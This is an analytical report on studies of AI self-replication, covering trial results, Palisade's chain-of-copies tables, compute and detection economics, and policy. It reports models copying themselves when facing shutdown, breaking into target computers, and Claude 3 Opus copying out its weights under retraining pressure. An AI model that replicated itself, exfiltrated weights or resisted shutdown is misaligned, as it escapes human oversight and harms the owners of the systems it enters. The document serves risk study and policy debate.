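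With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that the task amounted to copying files, starting programs and fixing errors, which language models already do well. The systems didn't have to earn money or acquire computers, both of which are part of METR's definition of autonomous replication. The post also found no reported success rates for two further scenarios, one in which a copy made another copy and one in which a system replicated when someone tried to shut it down.

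In the shutdown scenario, the researchers had arranged for the system to receive an instruction to replicate. The result therefore suggests that a person could build an agent that is hard to shut down, but not that the agent had any wish to survive. The main experiment showed that the systems could start a second instance on equipment their operators controlled, which is a real ability but much less than the paper's title suggests.

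In the group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each and report that 11 replicated themselves at least once. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, and the success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion. Some of the other 21 systems may also be able to replicate themselves, since a system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials 35% of the time.

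This time each system had to copy itself to a target device that it could already access. The researchers chose models that anyone can run locally, because a copy that relies on a remote model isn't really separate. If the provider turns the model off, both the original and the copy stop. They also describe systems that learned during an unrelated task that people intended to shut them down, and then copied themselves without being told to.

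### A chain of copies in 2026

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, required the agents to break into the target computer as well. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites this study. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a working copy, first without the runs in which the model refused and then with them:

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Refusals excluded | All runs |
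|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different model. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can spread another model, not how well it can replicate itself. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction and produced a chain of three copies on computers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment.

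*R* depends on both these success rates and the number of attempts each copy makes. At 33%, a copy that tries four targets before someone removes it makes 1.3 further copies on average. At 6%, the rate for the larger Qwen model at the third step of a chain, each copy would need to make about 17 attempts for *R* to exceed 1.

Real targets would also be harder. Each test computer had one deliberately simple weakness and no defensive software, and the instructions named the target. Air and colleagues say that finding suitable computers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle, and they didn't test that. They call autonomous self-replication "no longer hypothetical", which is fair for undefended computers built for an experiment, but nobody has shown that it works against defended ones.

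### Whether a system would try

AISI defines self-replication as a system making copies of itself without an explicit prompt, so most of these trials don't count, because the systems were following instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

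Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control group. These results show that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so a low rate in ordinary tests is less reassuring.

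A person could also release a replicating agent on purpose, and then the agent's own inclinations matter much less. The Singapore Consensus reports fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species online.

### What an outside copy still needs

An outside copy needs a way to get computing power, such as money, and a way to avoid removal. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end graphics processors, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one processor, at $1 to $2 an hour. To cover this cost, a copy of the smaller model would have to earn roughly $700 to $1,500 a month.

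Researchers disagree about how much the need for computing power would limit self-replication. Some think it would be hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime but fairly easy to stop them from buying computing power. Others doubt that stopping the purchases would be easy, because it would mean policing everyone who rents a powerful server. METR said in 2024 that it saw no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

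They also disagree about detection. Hintze expects that people would easily notice a current large model spreading covertly, because it needs so much storage and computing power. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but point out that large transfers and heavy processor use are normal in the AI industry. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the organisations in a 2024 security report took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. Both views may be right, since a language model would stand out on an accountant's office server but perhaps not in a data centre that already runs many of them.

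Air and colleagues suggest that a system could also reduce the hardware it needs by training a less demanding model on its own output. Hintze tested a related idea with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by training a new model of the same size on its output. After about two days on a high-end processor, the new model had recovered only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Better methods may recover more, but for now copying the files takes much less computing and loses none of the original's ability.

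Some agents can replicate without moving a model. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw are defined by text files of around 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth the size of the larger Qwen model. The company's agent is similar, since it uses its vendor's model over the internet.

Those files could spread much more easily than a copy of a model, but they would still need a model to run on. The vendor could cut off every copy that uses its service if it can identify the accounts they use. It could not cut off copies that switch to an open model on a rented server, though the switch may make them less capable.

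### Principles, policies and laws

Under Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and others have endorsed since 2017, AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Pan, Dai and colleagues describe the principles as warning that these abilities are enough for AI to outsmart humanity, which goes well beyond Principle 22. The principle doesn't ban replication, and its wording covers only systems designed for it, so it would not apply to an agent that starts copying itself because copies help with some other task.

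Developers once treated replication as a major threshold. OpenAI listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks, and Anthropic's first safety policy made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced autonomous replication in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that doesn't by itself require those safeguards, and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

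The companies made these changes while the measured abilities were rising quickly. They may have good reasons, since replication is hard to separate from general skill with computers, and their policies still cover other dangerous abilities. But a test result that once would have required them to act no longer automatically does.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act includes models that make copies of themselves among the risks that international discussions have identified. A recital helps people interpret the law but doesn't impose a duty. The Act's binding rule is more general and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Computer misuse laws already apply to a person who deliberately releases a program that breaks into other people's servers. These laws help less when nobody intended the release, and a conviction doesn't remove the copies.
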